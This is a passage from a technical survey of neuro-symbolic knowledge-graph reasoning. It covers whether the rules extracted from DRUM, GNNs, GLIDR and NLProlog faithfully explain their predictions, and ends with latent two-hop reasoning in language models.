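3. son(X, Y) ← mother(Z, X) ∧ son(Z, Y)

The first rule is correct. The second makes a man the son of his own siblings, and the third requires Z to be both a mother and a son. Both wrong rules reuse a condition from the first. For "wife", even the top rule is wrong, because it requires Y to be the husband of X's husband.

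### Adding sub-models

DRUM runs N sub-models side by side and adds up their results. With v for the starting entity, M_k for the table of relation k, and T for the maximum rule length, the scores are:

v × Σ_j Π_t (Σ_k a_{j,t}^k M_k), with j from 1 to N and t from 1 to T

Each sub-model j has its own weights a. One relation links every entity to itself, so a shorter rule can fill the remaining steps with that relation. This replaces Neural-LP's memory.

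Two sub-models are enough for the uncle example. The first gives a weight of 0.6 to brother and then 1 to mother, and the second gives 0.4 to husband and then 1 to aunt. The correct rules get confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the mixed rules get 0. Sadeghian and colleagues show that r sub-models can represent any r rules with any confidences, without adding unwanted rules, but training isn't guaranteed to find those weights. Their experiments used only three or four sub-models, so a relation that needs more rules may still get some incorrect mixed rules.

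The weights come from recurrent networks that read the sequence of steps in both directions. DRUM uses the same networks for all the relations it learns to predict, so a pattern it learns for one can help with another. For instance, "father of" can't be followed by "wife of", whatever relation the rule predicts.

The extra sub-models improved accuracy on some graphs. On Family, with rules of up to three conditions, DRUM ranked the correct answer first for 91% of queries with four sub-models and 85% with one, compared with 80% for Neural-LP. On Kinship, with up to two conditions, Neural-LP did better, at 48% compared with 44% for DRUM with four sub-models. On FB15K-237, DRUM's mean reciprocal rank was 0.343 with three conditions and 0.250 with two, close to the 0.24 reported for Neural-LP. Much of DRUM's lead on that graph seems to come from longer rules.

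To compare the rules, the researchers gave two computer science students the ranked lists from Neural-LP and DRUM for three family relations, without saying which system had produced which list. The students marked the first rule in each list that they thought was wrong. For "sister", Neural-LP's list had 3 correct rules before the first error and DRUM's had 10. For "father" the numbers were 2 and 5, and for "uncle" both lists had 6. The test is very small, and it measures whether the rules are true of families, not whether they account for the network's predictions.

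### Two flu patients

The rules that the standard procedure extracts from DRUM don't account for most of its predictions. Wang and colleagues proved that a DRUM score, like a Neural-LP score, is a sum over rules of a weight times the number of matches. They then ran the standard procedure on 12 benchmarks at four thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. The extracted rules never derived more than 6.25% of the facts that DRUM predicted, and in 5 of the 48 cases they derived none. Lowering the threshold did not help consistently. Besides failing to count matches, the standard procedure underrates short rules. As in Neural-LP, the network can apply a short rule in several ways and adds up the confidences, but the procedure keeps only the largest.

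Their main example is a model that suggests diagnoses. It has a single sub-model, with a weight of 1 on contact at the first step and 1 on diagnose at the second. Starting from Alice, the score for flu is therefore the number of people she has met who have flu. The model's threshold is 1.5:

| Alice has met | Score for flu | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, who has flu | 1 | none |
| Bob and Carol, who both have flu | 2 | diagnose(Alice, flu) |

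The standard procedure can only build the rule that one flu patient is enough, with a confidence of 1. If the extraction threshold is also 1.5, it discards this rule and leaves the diagnosis unexplained. If the threshold is below 1, it keeps the rule, which then gives Alice a flu diagnosis after she meets Bob alone. The exact rule is:

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z₁) ∧ diagnose(Z₁, Y) ∧ contact(X, Z₂) ∧ diagnose(Z₂, Y) ∧ Z₁ ≠ Z₂

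Without the last condition, Z₁ and Z₂ could both be Bob. The inequality works only if different names stand for different people. If the records also list Bob as Robert, both the rule and the network will count him as two patients.

### Why exact rule sets explode

Wang and colleagues call a rule multipath if it requires a certain number of different matches for one or more chains of conditions. They prove that a finite set of multipath rules can reproduce any DRUM model exactly.

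To see how the procedure works, suppose a second model gives 0.2 for every flu patient Alice has met and 0.14 for every symptom she has that indicates flu. Its threshold is 0.5. Three patients are enough without any symptoms, and four symptoms are enough without any patients, so the procedure never needs to count beyond three patients or four symptoms. This limit is what keeps the rule set finite. The procedure then goes through all 4 × 5 = 20 combinations and writes a rule for each one that scores above 0.5. There are 12 of these, but the following four cover the rest:

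- three patients
- two patients and one symptom
- one patient and three symptoms
- four symptoms

A real model gives some weight to every chain of relations, and the procedure has to consider every combination of chains. The Family graph has 12 relations, or 24 with their reverses. This gives 24 chains with one condition and 24² = 576 with two. Even if each of these 600 chains could appear in a rule at most once, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10¹⁸⁰.

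For a graph that seldom changes, Wang and colleagues have a procedure that needs less computation. It runs the model on that graph and, for each predicted fact, finds all the chains that link the two entities. It then writes a single rule that requires each of those chains to have as many matches as it has in the graph, up to the limit. If the limit is three and Alice has met seven flu patients and has two symptoms, the rule requires three patients and two symptoms. These rules are sound on every dataset, but they are guaranteed to cover all predictions only on the graph they came from.

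This took less than three minutes on every benchmark. The slowest was NELL-995 V1, where some entities have so many links that there were up to 1.5 million paths to examine.

### Two simpler networks

The alternative is to change the network so that exact rules are easier to extract. Wang and colleagues tested two versions, which use maxima in place of some or all of the sums, as in max-Neural-LP:

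- SMDRUM takes the best match within each sub-model and adds up the results of the sub-models. With three sub-models, its rules can combine up to three chains, but they can't count matches of the same chain. It can learn to diagnose flu from one symptom and one contact with a patient, but it can't require two patients.
- MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the sub-models, so each of its rules is a single chain. It can't combine a symptom with a contact. It can't even learn that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there, because this needs two separate links between the same person and country.

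Exact extraction was practical only for MMDRUM. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, so adding conditions never raises a rule's confidence. The program can therefore drop a partial rule as soon as its confidence is at or below the threshold. Extraction took less than ten seconds on every benchmark. Exact extraction from an SMDRUM model with three sub-models and up to three conditions had not finished after three hours on FB15K-237 V1, one of the smaller graphs.

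To measure accuracy, the researchers asked each network to tell missing facts from an equal number of false ones. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | DRUM F1 | SMDRUM F1 | MMDRUM F1 | DRUM accuracy | MMDRUM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 V1 | 45.9 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| FB15K-237 V2 | 56.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 54.0 |
| FB15K-237 V3 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 55.1 |
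| FB15K-237 V4 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 57.1 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| NELL-995 V1 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 31.9 | 87.0 | 59.5 |
| NELL-995 V2 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| NELL-995 V3 | 69.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| NELL-995 V4 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| WN18RR V1 | 74.8 | 71.0 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| WN18RR V2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 80.4 | 58.5 |
| WN18RR V3 | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.1 | 63.8 | 39.5 |
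| WN18RR V4 | 72.9 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 77.9 | 65.8 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 93.1 |

(The scores are not comparable with those for max-Neural-LP, because these networks used shorter rules and a different split of the data.)

On eight of the 13 benchmarks, MMDRUM's F1 score was within two points of DRUM's or higher. Half of the test facts are true, so always answering "true" would give an F1 score of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%. DRUM's F1 scores are below 66.7 on every version of FB15K-237 and only a few points above it on V2 to V4 of NELL-995. The restriction did little harm on these graphs partly because DRUM's scores were already low. On four of the five benchmarks where DRUM classified more than 70% of the facts correctly, MMDRUM's accuracy was between 10.6 and 27.5 points lower. On the fifth, Family, MMDRUM did better.

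The losses differed between the datasets. On NELL-995 V1, everything MMDRUM accepted was true, but it found only 19% of the missing facts, compared with 76% for DRUM. SMDRUM found 70%, so adding up the sub-models mattered far more on this dataset than counting matches. Part of MMDRUM's shortfall may come from where its threshold was set, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold, fell less sharply, from 84.4 to 66.9. On WN18RR V2, MMDRUM found slightly more of the missing facts than DRUM, but only 57.3% of what it accepted was true, compared with 100% for DRUM.

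### Whether people can read an exact rule

MMDRUM's rules are short enough to check, and some are wrong. One of its top rules on Family is uncle(X, Y) ← brother(X, Z) ∧ uncle(Z, Y). This often holds, but it also implies that a father with a brother is his own child's uncle. Because MMDRUM's rule set is faithful, we know the network makes this mistake in every family that fits the pattern. We learn less from a wrong rule produced by DRUM's standard extraction, because the rule may have fallen below the threshold that makes extraction sound.

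Multipath rules are much harder to read, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The rule for three flu patients needs six conditions and three inequalities. A rule for 101 patients would need 202 conditions and 5,050 inequalities. Much of this complexity comes from the notation, since "at least 101 flu patients" means the same thing and is easy to understand.

The combinations are a more serious problem. The model with patients and symptoms predicts flu if 0.2 × patients + 0.14 × symptoms is above 0.5. It takes four rules to express this one-line calculation, and they don't show the weight of each kind of evidence. A reader is probably better off with the weights than with the exact rules when only a few chains matter, but neither is readable when there are hundreds.

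The rules for a fixed dataset have a related weakness, which is that they can include facts the prediction doesn't need. If a rule bases Alice's diagnosis on three patients and two symptoms, a doctor can check all five facts, but she can't tell from the rule that the three patients would have been enough.

SMDRUM's rules are shorter but often contain irrelevant conditions. Under one rule, X is Y's sister if X is the sister of one of Y's sisters and also the sister of someone whose brother is Y. The second condition adds little. Wang and colleagues regard many of these extra conditions as signs of overfitting.

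### Exact rules for graph neural networks

Graph neural networks raise the same issue of how to count matches. Tena Cucala and colleagues had already reproduced some of these networks exactly with Datalog, but Morris and colleagues point out that the networks they reproduced can predict a new link only between entities that the graph already links directly. Socrates and Greece have no direct link in our example, so such a network could not predict his native country.

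Morris and colleagues studied networks that can score any pair of entities, provided that added facts never lower a score. They show how to build an equivalent Datalog program when such a network takes the maximum over an entity's neighbours. In principle, a computer can list all rules up to a certain size and keep those that pass the soundness test.

The rules have a tree-like form that rules out genuine two-hop reasoning. One set of conditions starts from X and another from Y, and the two sets share no variables. If the birthplace rule is sound for the network, a more general rule of this form must be sound too, for example:

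native_country(X, Y) ← born_in(X, Z₁) ∧ located_in(Z₂, Y)

Under this rule, everyone with a recorded birthplace is a native of every country that contains a recorded place. The network computes one vector for Socrates and another for Greece, each from the surrounding facts, and compares them. It has no label that identifies Athens, so it can't check that the city where Socrates was born is the one located in Greece. The exact rule set shows that the network cannot use the bridge entity, which would be hard to learn from its accuracy.

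Many graph networks average over an entity's neighbours instead of taking the maximum or the sum. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that some of these have no equivalent even in first-order logic, whose conditions can also use "not" and "for all". For example, a network might predict flu when at least half of a person's contacts have it. Rules with inequalities can express "at least two" or "at least ten", but no fixed rule can express "at least half" for every possible number of contacts.

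Averaging also limits which simple rules can be sound. Suppose a rule predicts flu for anyone who has at least one contact with flu. We can keep adding healthy contacts until the share with flu is close to zero. If the network still predicts flu, the state of the contacts hardly matters, so a simpler rule that requires only a contact, with or without flu, is also sound. For this reason, Morris and Horrocks explain each prediction separately, with a rule from a restricted part of first-order logic. They also found nonsensical rules that were sound for networks with good test scores.

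Similarly, according to *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), describing graph neural networks exactly in the general case requires additions to first-order logic, such as terms for counting.

### Rules with branches and loops

GLIDR, the 2025 system whose extracted rules were less accurate than its network, can learn conditions that DRUM's chains cannot express. A rule with n variables has one slot for each pair of variables, or n(n − 1)/2 slots in total. Each slot holds a weighted mixture of relations, with "no condition" as one of the options.

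To test whether a rule applies, GLIDR keeps a list of candidate entities for each variable and repeatedly removes those that fail a condition. If any list becomes empty, the rule does not apply. After extraction, when each slot holds definite relations, GLIDR does not count matches, which makes it closer to ordinary logic than DRUM.

Johnson and colleagues point out that this test can still fail when the conditions form a loop. For example, a rule might require X to have a pupil who is a citizen of the country containing the pupil's city of birth. Suppose X has two pupils. Ann was born in Athens and is an Italian citizen, and Ben was born in Rome and is a Greek citizen. The lists of candidates are then Ann and Ben for the pupil, Athens and Rome for the city, and Greece and Italy for the country. Every candidate satisfies each of its conditions with something on another list, so no list shrinks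 and GLIDR accepts the rule, even though neither pupil meets all the conditions together. An extracted rule with a loop can therefore give different results in GLIDR and in an ordinary logic program.

On Kinships and UMLS, DRUM's network ranked the correct answer first for 46.0% and 66.0% of queries, and even GLIDR's extracted rules did so more often. But by mean reciprocal rank, DRUM's network did better on UMLS, with 0.80 against 0.67 for the extracted rules. On FB15K-237, GLIDR's network scored only 0.20 and DRUM's 0.34. GLIDR has to test every candidate answer separately, and ranking the answers for that graph took about 40 hours on four A100 graphics processors.

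Newer systems are designed to avoid the gap between network and rules. In *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a generator that gradually turns random noise into the body of a rule. Reinforcement learning then rewards rules that do well on counts from the graph, such as how often the head is true when the body matches. The generator is as opaque as any other network, but it outputs explicit rules, so no one has to extract them from its weights. As with AnyBURL, people can read each rule and check its counts without knowing how the program found it.

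*ANDRE* (2026) keeps the differentiable approach but uses a smooth minimum for "and" and a smooth maximum for "or". It reports better extracted rules and more resistance to wrong labels than earlier differentiable systems.

DRUM itself is no longer a strong baseline. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) compares systems on graphs with entities that were absent from training. On the first FB15K-237 benchmark, DRUM's mean reciprocal rank was 0.333, barely above Neural-LP's 0.325. NBFNet, a graph neural network, scored 0.422, and the best version of the paper's rule language model scored 0.561. A user who chooses MMDRUM for its exact rules therefore gives up more accuracy than the comparison with DRUM suggests.

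## Explicit proofs over learned similarity in NLProlog

The rule learners discussed so far need a knowledge graph in which each relation has one fixed name. NLProlog applies rules directly to sentences. A logic prover builds a proof for each answer, and learned vectors determine whether two differently worded expressions match. Readers can see from the proof which sentences and rules the answer depends on. But Weber and colleagues found that much of the system's accuracy came from the vectors, and that a high similarity between two entities could replace a hop.

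### Working backwards from the goal

NLProlog builds on Prolog, a logic programming language that answers questions by backward chaining. It starts from the statement to prove, called the goal, and looks for facts and rules that would establish it. Take the goal born_in(Socrates, Greece) and the birthplace rule, born_in(X, Z) ← born_in(X, Y) ∧ located_in(Y, Z):

1. The prover checks whether the goal is a known fact. It isn't.
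2. It looks for a rule whose head matches the goal. The birthplace rule does if X is Socrates and Z is Greece.
3. It puts these values into the body, which gives two new goals, born_in(Socrates, Y) and located_in(Y, Greece).
4. The fact born_in(Socrates, Athens) proves the first goal and sets Y to Athens.
5. The second goal is now located_in(Athens, Greece), which is a known fact, so the proof is complete.

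The matching operation is called unification. A variable can take any value, but two names match only if they are identical. If the database contained lies_in(Athens, Greece) instead, the proof would fail at the last step.

### Matching by similarity

NLProlog gets its facts from text with very little processing. A standard tool finds the names in each sentence, and the program stores a fact for every pair of names, with the rest of the sentence as the relation. From "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus", it makes three facts. One links Socrates to Athens by the relation "ENT1 was born in ENT2 and his father was Sophronicus". Weber and colleagues also tried tools that extract shorter relations, but these missed so many facts that accuracy fell significantly.

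A relation that long will almost never be identical to anything in a rule. NLProlog therefore uses weak unification, an idea from fuzzy logic in which two different symbols match to the degree that they are similar. Identical symbols match with a score of 1. For any others, a network turns each symbol s into a vector e(s), and the score is:

similarity(s₁, s₂) = ½ × (1 + e(s₁)·e(s₂) / (‖e(s₁)‖ ‖e(s₂)‖))

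The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 0 for opposite vectors. The prover rejects a match if its similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments. This threshold is lenient because it excludes only vectors more than 90 degrees apart.

NLProlog encodes sentences with Sent2Vec, a pretrained encoder that stays fixed, and passes the resulting vectors through a small trained network. Relations in rules and questions have their own vectors and trained layer, because the same word can mean different things in rules and questions. In a question, for example, "parent" might mean "is the parent of" or "has the parent".

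### One proof in numbers

NLProlog can use handwritten rules, but it mostly learns rules from templates, as the earlier neural theorem prover did. A template fixes the form of a rule, such as p₁(X, Z) ← p₂(X, Y) ∧ p₃(Y, Z), and leaves the relations open. Each relation starts as a random vector, which training then adjusts. The experiments used only six rules: two of the form above, two of the form p(X, Y) ← q(X, Y), and two of the form p(X, Y) ← q(Y, X).

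Suppose the question asks for Socrates's birth_country, Greece is one of the candidates, and the text contains "Socrates was born in Athens" and "Athens belongs to Greece". After training, the vectors might give these matches:

| Match | Cosine | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| birth_country and p₁ | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| p₂ and "ENT1 was born in ENT2" | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| p₃ and "ENT1 belongs to ENT2" | 0.6 | 0.80 |

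The names match exactly, so they don't lower the score. NLProlog can combine the similarities by taking their product, 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684, or their minimum, 0.80. Every inexact match lowers the product, while the minimum depends only on the worst match.

The prover searches for proofs up to a maximum depth, which was 3 in the experiments. Each candidate gets the score of its best proof, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. Neither the product nor the minimum can rise as a proof gets longer, so once the prover has a proof of Greece with a score of 0.684, it can drop every partial proof of Greece that scores below that. Weber and colleagues found this pruning crucial for making the search practical.

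Training raises the score of the correct answer's best proof and lowers the score of the best-scoring wrong candidate. The search doesn't have to be differentiable, because gradient descent uses only the score of the proof the search finds.

The prover can also reach Greece by a shorter proof. It can match the goal birth_country(Socrates, Greece) directly with "Athens belongs to Greece", provided that birth_country is similar enough to "ENT1 belongs to ENT2" and Socrates is similar enough to Athens. If these similarities are 0.85 and 0.86, their product is 0.731 and their minimum is 0.85. The short proof then scores higher than the correct one whether scores are combined by product or minimum, even though it matches a person to a city. Since only the best proof counts, training on this question would raise the short proof's score further, much as MINERVA's training can increase a spurious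 path's lead.

### Why proofs multiply in the neural theorem prover

NLProlog's direct predecessor is the neural theorem prover, which Rocktäschel and Riedel built for knowledge graphs in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017). The prover also scores matches by vector similarity, but uses exp(−distance) instead of the cosine. A proof's score is the minimum of its similarities, and a goal's score is the maximum over its proofs.

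The exponential is never zero, so any two names match to some degree. Ordinary Prolog abandons a proof as soon as two names differ, but the neural theorem prover can stop early only if two expressions have different numbers of arguments or if a proof would use the same rule twice. It therefore has to consider absurd proofs. In an example from the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the prover derives child(bob, an) directly from mother(an, bob) by matching "child" with "mother" and "bob" with "an".

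Rocktäschel and Riedel count the proofs for a rule with two conditions and a graph of 1,000 facts. The first condition matches all 1,000 facts, and each match supplies a value for the variable that links the conditions. For each of those values, the second condition again matches all 1,000 facts, giving 1,000,000 proofs. A third condition would raise this to a billion. They reduced the number of proofs by keeping only the best few matches of the first condition, but still tested the prover only on small graphs, the largest of which had 272 entities.

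Learning was also difficult because all vectors start out random and only the best proof of each goal leads to updates. On Kinship, the prover's mean reciprocal rank was 0.60, compared with 0.81 for ComplEx, a model that scores each fact directly from its vectors. When Rocktäschel and Riedel trained the two models together on shared vectors, the prover reached 0.80 on Kinship and 0.93 on UMLS, where ComplEx scored 0.89.

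To print a learned rule, the program replaces each of its vectors with the name of the closest known relation. One rule learned from a graph of countries is:

locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z) ∧ neighborOf(Z, W) ∧ locatedIn(W, Y)

The rule's confidence is 0.32. Unlike a confidence in Neural-LP, this is the lowest of the similarities between the rule's vectors and the names printed for them. No proof that uses the rule can score higher than this. A value as low as 0.32 means that the printed rule only roughly matches what the prover uses.

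### Rules made to fit the goal

A prover builds fewer proofs if it tries fewer rules and facts. Rocktäschel's thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), suggested training a model to select promising rules. In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) first tried a simpler method that considers only the facts and rules closest to each goal. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) introduced conditional theorem provers, which instead use a trained component to generate a few rules from the goal's relation. For a goal about grandparents, it might generate only the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. On Nations, a small graph of relations between countries, two rules per goal were enough, while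 the neural theorem prover had to try sixty.

The component comes in three versions. The simplest multiplies the goal's vector by learned matrices to get the new rule's vectors, which need not be close to those of any named relation. The second builds each condition as a weighted mixture of known relations. The third stores a list of rules and mixes them. Minervini and colleagues introduced the third version because the rules of a black-box network can be hard to inspect. But mixing produces blended states again. If the component gives equal weight to two stored rules, the prover uses a rule halfway between them, and printing the nearest relation names doesn't show that the rule is a blend.

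Choosing from fewer rules had little effect on accuracy. On UMLS, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.852, against 0.857 for the better of two versions of the 2019 method, and on Kinship it was 0.764 against 0.759. The conditional provers also did well on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relations. They trained on graphs with two to four links and were tested on graphs with up to ten, where the accuracy of most other networks fell quickly. The family relations in these tests came as a labelled graph, whereas Weber and colleagues needed a prover for ordinary text. They kept the number of proofs manageable through the similarity threshold, pruning and pretrained vectors.

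### Accuracy against neural readers

Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog on two collections of questions that often require information from several documents. Each question gives an entity, a relation and a list of candidate answers. MedHop is about interactions between drugs, which a system has to infer from text about proteins. The researchers also took four relations from WikiHop, which covers general knowledge, and treated each as a separate dataset.

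They compared NLProlog with BiDAF and FastQA, two neural networks that pick an answer out of the text. Neither can use the list of candidates, so the researchers also ran versions that return the candidate closest to the extracted answer, as well as a BiDAF model trained on all of WikiHop. The table gives the best version of each baseline for each dataset, along with two reduced versions of NLProlog. All figures are percentages of correct answers on the development sets:

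| System | MedHop | Publisher | Developer | Country | Record label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 42.98 | 75.93 | 68.97 | 66.49 | 78.09 |
| FastQA | 52.63 | 75.93 | 62.07 | 64.95 | 78.09 |
| NLProlog | 65.78 | 83.33 | 68.97 | 77.84 | 79.51 |
| NLProlog without rules | 64.33 | 83.33 | 68.97 | 74.23 | 74.91 |
| NLProlog without the trained entity layer | 37.13 | 68.52 | 41.38 | 72.16 | 64.66 |

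NLProlog was best on four datasets and tied with BiDAF on the fifth, but some of these datasets are very small. It led by only 4 questions out of 54 on "publisher" and 4 out of 283 on "record label". The result for "country" is stronger, with 22 more correct answers out of 194.

NLProlog's accuracy on MedHop fell from 65.78% on the development set to 29.3% on the hidden test set. The test score was still 6.1 points above FastQA's, but 18.5 points below BiDAF's. FastQA's score fell by a similar proportion, and the published test scores for the two baselines come from different implementations, so the comparison is not exact. Weber and colleagues couldn't diagnose the drop because they had no access to the test questions. The drop makes the development score poor evidence that NLProlog reasons well about drugs.

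On WikiHop questions for which annotators had unanimously agreed that the documents contain the correct answer, NLProlog's accuracy was 3.08 points higher than on the full sets, while BiDAF's was 3.26 points lower and FastQA's was 3.63 points lower. Weber and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may make NLProlog less dependent on accidental correlations between questions and text.

### Most of the accuracy survives without rules

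Without rules, the prover can only match a question with a single stored fact, so every proof uses one sentence and has no explicit hop. Yet removing the rules lowered accuracy on MedHop only from 65.78% to 64.33% and made no difference for "publisher" and "developer". The rules helped by 3.6 points on "country" and 4.6 points on "record label".

The other reduced version lacks the trained layer that adjusts the entity vectors. Its accuracy on MedHop fell by almost 29 points, to 37.13%. On every dataset, removing this layer lowered accuracy more than removing the rules did. Weber and colleagues concluded that much of the reasoning consists of finding a suitable transformation of the entity vectors.

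The comparison leaves some room for other explanations. The version without rules was trained from scratch, so it may have learned to do with entity vectors what the full system does partly with rules. Its accuracy shows that the rules are mostly unnecessary, not that the full system doesn't use them. Some entity matches are also legitimate. A record company may appear under a short name in one document and its full name in another, and a system that can't match the two will score lower even if it reasons just as well. Still, the published proofs confirm that some matches replace a hop.

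### A concert hall that counts as a city

One of NLProlog's proofs shows that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia. The hall is in Saint Petersburg, and Saint Petersburg is in Russia, so a sound proof needs two hops with the city as the bridge entity. NLProlog instead learned vectors for the hall and the city that were similar enough to match, so it could apply information about the city to the hall. A similarity score thus replaced the first hop.

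The proof shows the match and its similarity score, but not why the two vectors are close. They might be close because the hall is in the city, because both names are Russian, or because the names occur in similar sentences. A concert hall in Moscow could match Saint Petersburg for either of the last two reasons, and NLProlog would still answer Russia. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that the system had located the hall.

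Treating a hall as its city is harmless when the question is about countries, since both are always in the same country. For a question about population, the same match would give the hall several million inhabitants. A rule with the condition located_in(X, Y) would avoid this mistake by making explicit how the two entities are related and which conclusions follow. Weber and colleagues tested one relation at a time, so the vectors never had to work for both kinds of question, and they list training on several relations together as future work.

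Errors on WikiHop show the same weakness. In 49% of 55 examined questions that NLProlog got wrong and a neural baseline got right, the prover had matched the wrong entities, mainly because it relied on crude regularities. For instance, it would choose a record label because the label came from the same country as the artist. In another 22%, it had the right entities but used a sentence that did not express the relation in question. In 25%, its answer was correct but the dataset counted a different candidate as the answer.

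The paper shows three proofs to illustrate how NLProlog combines rules. Two come from the version without the trained entity layer, which was much less accurate on most of the datasets. The proofs that look most like reasoning may therefore not be typical of the version with the high scores.

### What a reader can still check

The proof faithfully explains how the score was calculated. It lists the sentences, rules and matches that produced the score, so anyone can recalculate it. A memory network's attention weights don't determine its answer in this way. However, the proof doesn't explain why two vectors are similar, since that depends on the encoder and the trained layers.

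A reader can at least find the doubtful steps. Weak unification is meant to match differently worded relations, and a person can judge whether "belongs to" is a reasonable match for "located in". A match between two different entity names deserves more suspicion. It is fine if they are versions of the same name, but if one is a hall and the other a city, the proof is missing a hop, and the reader should look for a sentence that supplies it. Researchers could also replace the hall with one in Paris and see whether it still matches Saint Petersburg.

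Scoring a proof by its lowest similarity can make a doubtful chain of matches look better than it is. Maene and De Raedt (2023) illustrate this with colours in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between white and grey, 0.5 between grey and black, and 0.25 between white and black. A proof that matches white to black through grey then scores 0.5, twice as much as the direct match. Multiplying the similarities would give it 0.25, the same as the direct match.

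With NLProlog's cosine formula, an indirect match can score higher than a direct one even when the similarities are multiplied. Two vectors 120 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5. A vector halfway between them is 60 degrees from each, so it has a similarity of 0.75 to both, and the product is 0.5625. If the facts and rules allow a proof to go through this intermediate vector, the prover can accept a match that it would reject if it compared the two original vectors directly.

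Maene and De Raedt also proved that the neural theorem prover can give the same statement different scores under two logically equivalent programs. Their own system, DeepSoftLog, uses probabilities and a similarity measure under which matching two terms through a third never scores higher than matching them directly. It also lets the programmer choose which terms may match by similarity. The programmer could allow different wordings of a relation but require entities to match exactly, which would rule out the concert-hall proof. This restriction might also reduce accuracy, since NLProlog lost accuracy without its trained entity layer.

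### Newer ways to combine proofs and learning

In *Tensor Logic* (2025), Domingos makes the hidden hop a deliberate feature. In this programming language, rules and neural networks are both equations over tables of numbers, and objects with similar vectors "borrow" conclusions from each other in proportion to their similarity. A temperature setting controls how freely they borrow. Domingos describes reasoning at temperature zero as purely deductive and considers the method highly transparent, because a user can extract the intermediate results at any point. At higher temperatures, however, a user who extracts the hall's country would still have to find out whether it came from a fact about the hall or from the hall's similarity to a city.

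Setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make reasoning exact, at least with the formula Domingos gives, 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T)). As T approaches zero, it turns every positive score x into 1, including a weak similarity between two different objects. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe the exact case as one in which the vectors of different objects are also at right angles, so that their similarity is zero. They argue more generally that a result inherits the limits of every approximate component used to compute it. By this standard, an exact prover can't make NLProlog's conclusions exact, because almost every proof uses learned similarities.

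Other researchers keep the matching exact and first use a language model to translate the text into logic. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) describes this as a growing line of work, in which a symbolic program then does the multi-step reasoning and leaves an explicit proof. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025), the model writes Prolog code for mathematics problems and a solver runs it. Weber and colleagues had avoided translation into logic because they considered it too brittle. With translation, the missing hop has to appear as a written fact, such as located_in(Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall, Saint Petersburg), which a reader can check against the source. But the language model could instead write that the hall is in Russia without recording the city. The solver would accept that fact like any other, and the hop would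 have taken place inside the language model.

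## Two-hop questions inside a language model

A language model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing "Texas" first. The question takes two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the answer comes with no path, rule or proof to check. The model may have used Texas as a bridge entity inside its hidden states, or it may have learned from its training text that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas". In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found evidence of both at once.

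### Two lookups in one pass

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Attention can bring in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the state of the last token determines the next word. Both hops can fit into one pass through the layers:

1. At "Dallas", the early layers add facts about the city to the state. The model has already read "the state containing", so Texas can be among them.
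2. In the middle layers, attention copies Texas to the last token, "is".
3. The later layers combine Texas with the request for a capital and add Austin.

The order in which the layers retrieve the two facts matters, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once per token. Suppose only layer 6 of a ten-layer model can retrieve the capital of Texas. If layer 3 retrieves Texas and attention moves it to the last token by layer 5, layer 6 can retrieve Austin. If the model doesn't retrieve Texas until layer 7, layer 6 has already run without it, and the model fails even though its weights store both facts. To avoid this, the model would have to store the capital of Texas again in a later layer. Neural-LP doesn't need a second copy, because it can use every relation at every step. Writing "Texas" out also solves the problem, because the word then passes through all ten layers.

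### Reading an unfinished state with the logit lens

A model normally computes its scores for the next token, called logits, by rescaling the final state and multiplying it by an output matrix. The logit lens does the same with a state from an earlier layer, to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Suppose the output matrix contains the vector (1, 0) for Texas and (0, 1) for California, and the state at "Dallas" after layer 3 is (3, 1). Without the rescaling, Texas scores 3 and California scores 1, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

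The output matrix is trained for the last layer's coordinates, so the lens can miss Texas if an earlier layer encodes it in a different direction. The lens also scores single tokens, so researchers judge a longer name by its first token, which "New Mexico" may share with "New York".

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the lens to test each hop separately. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types and ran them on three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

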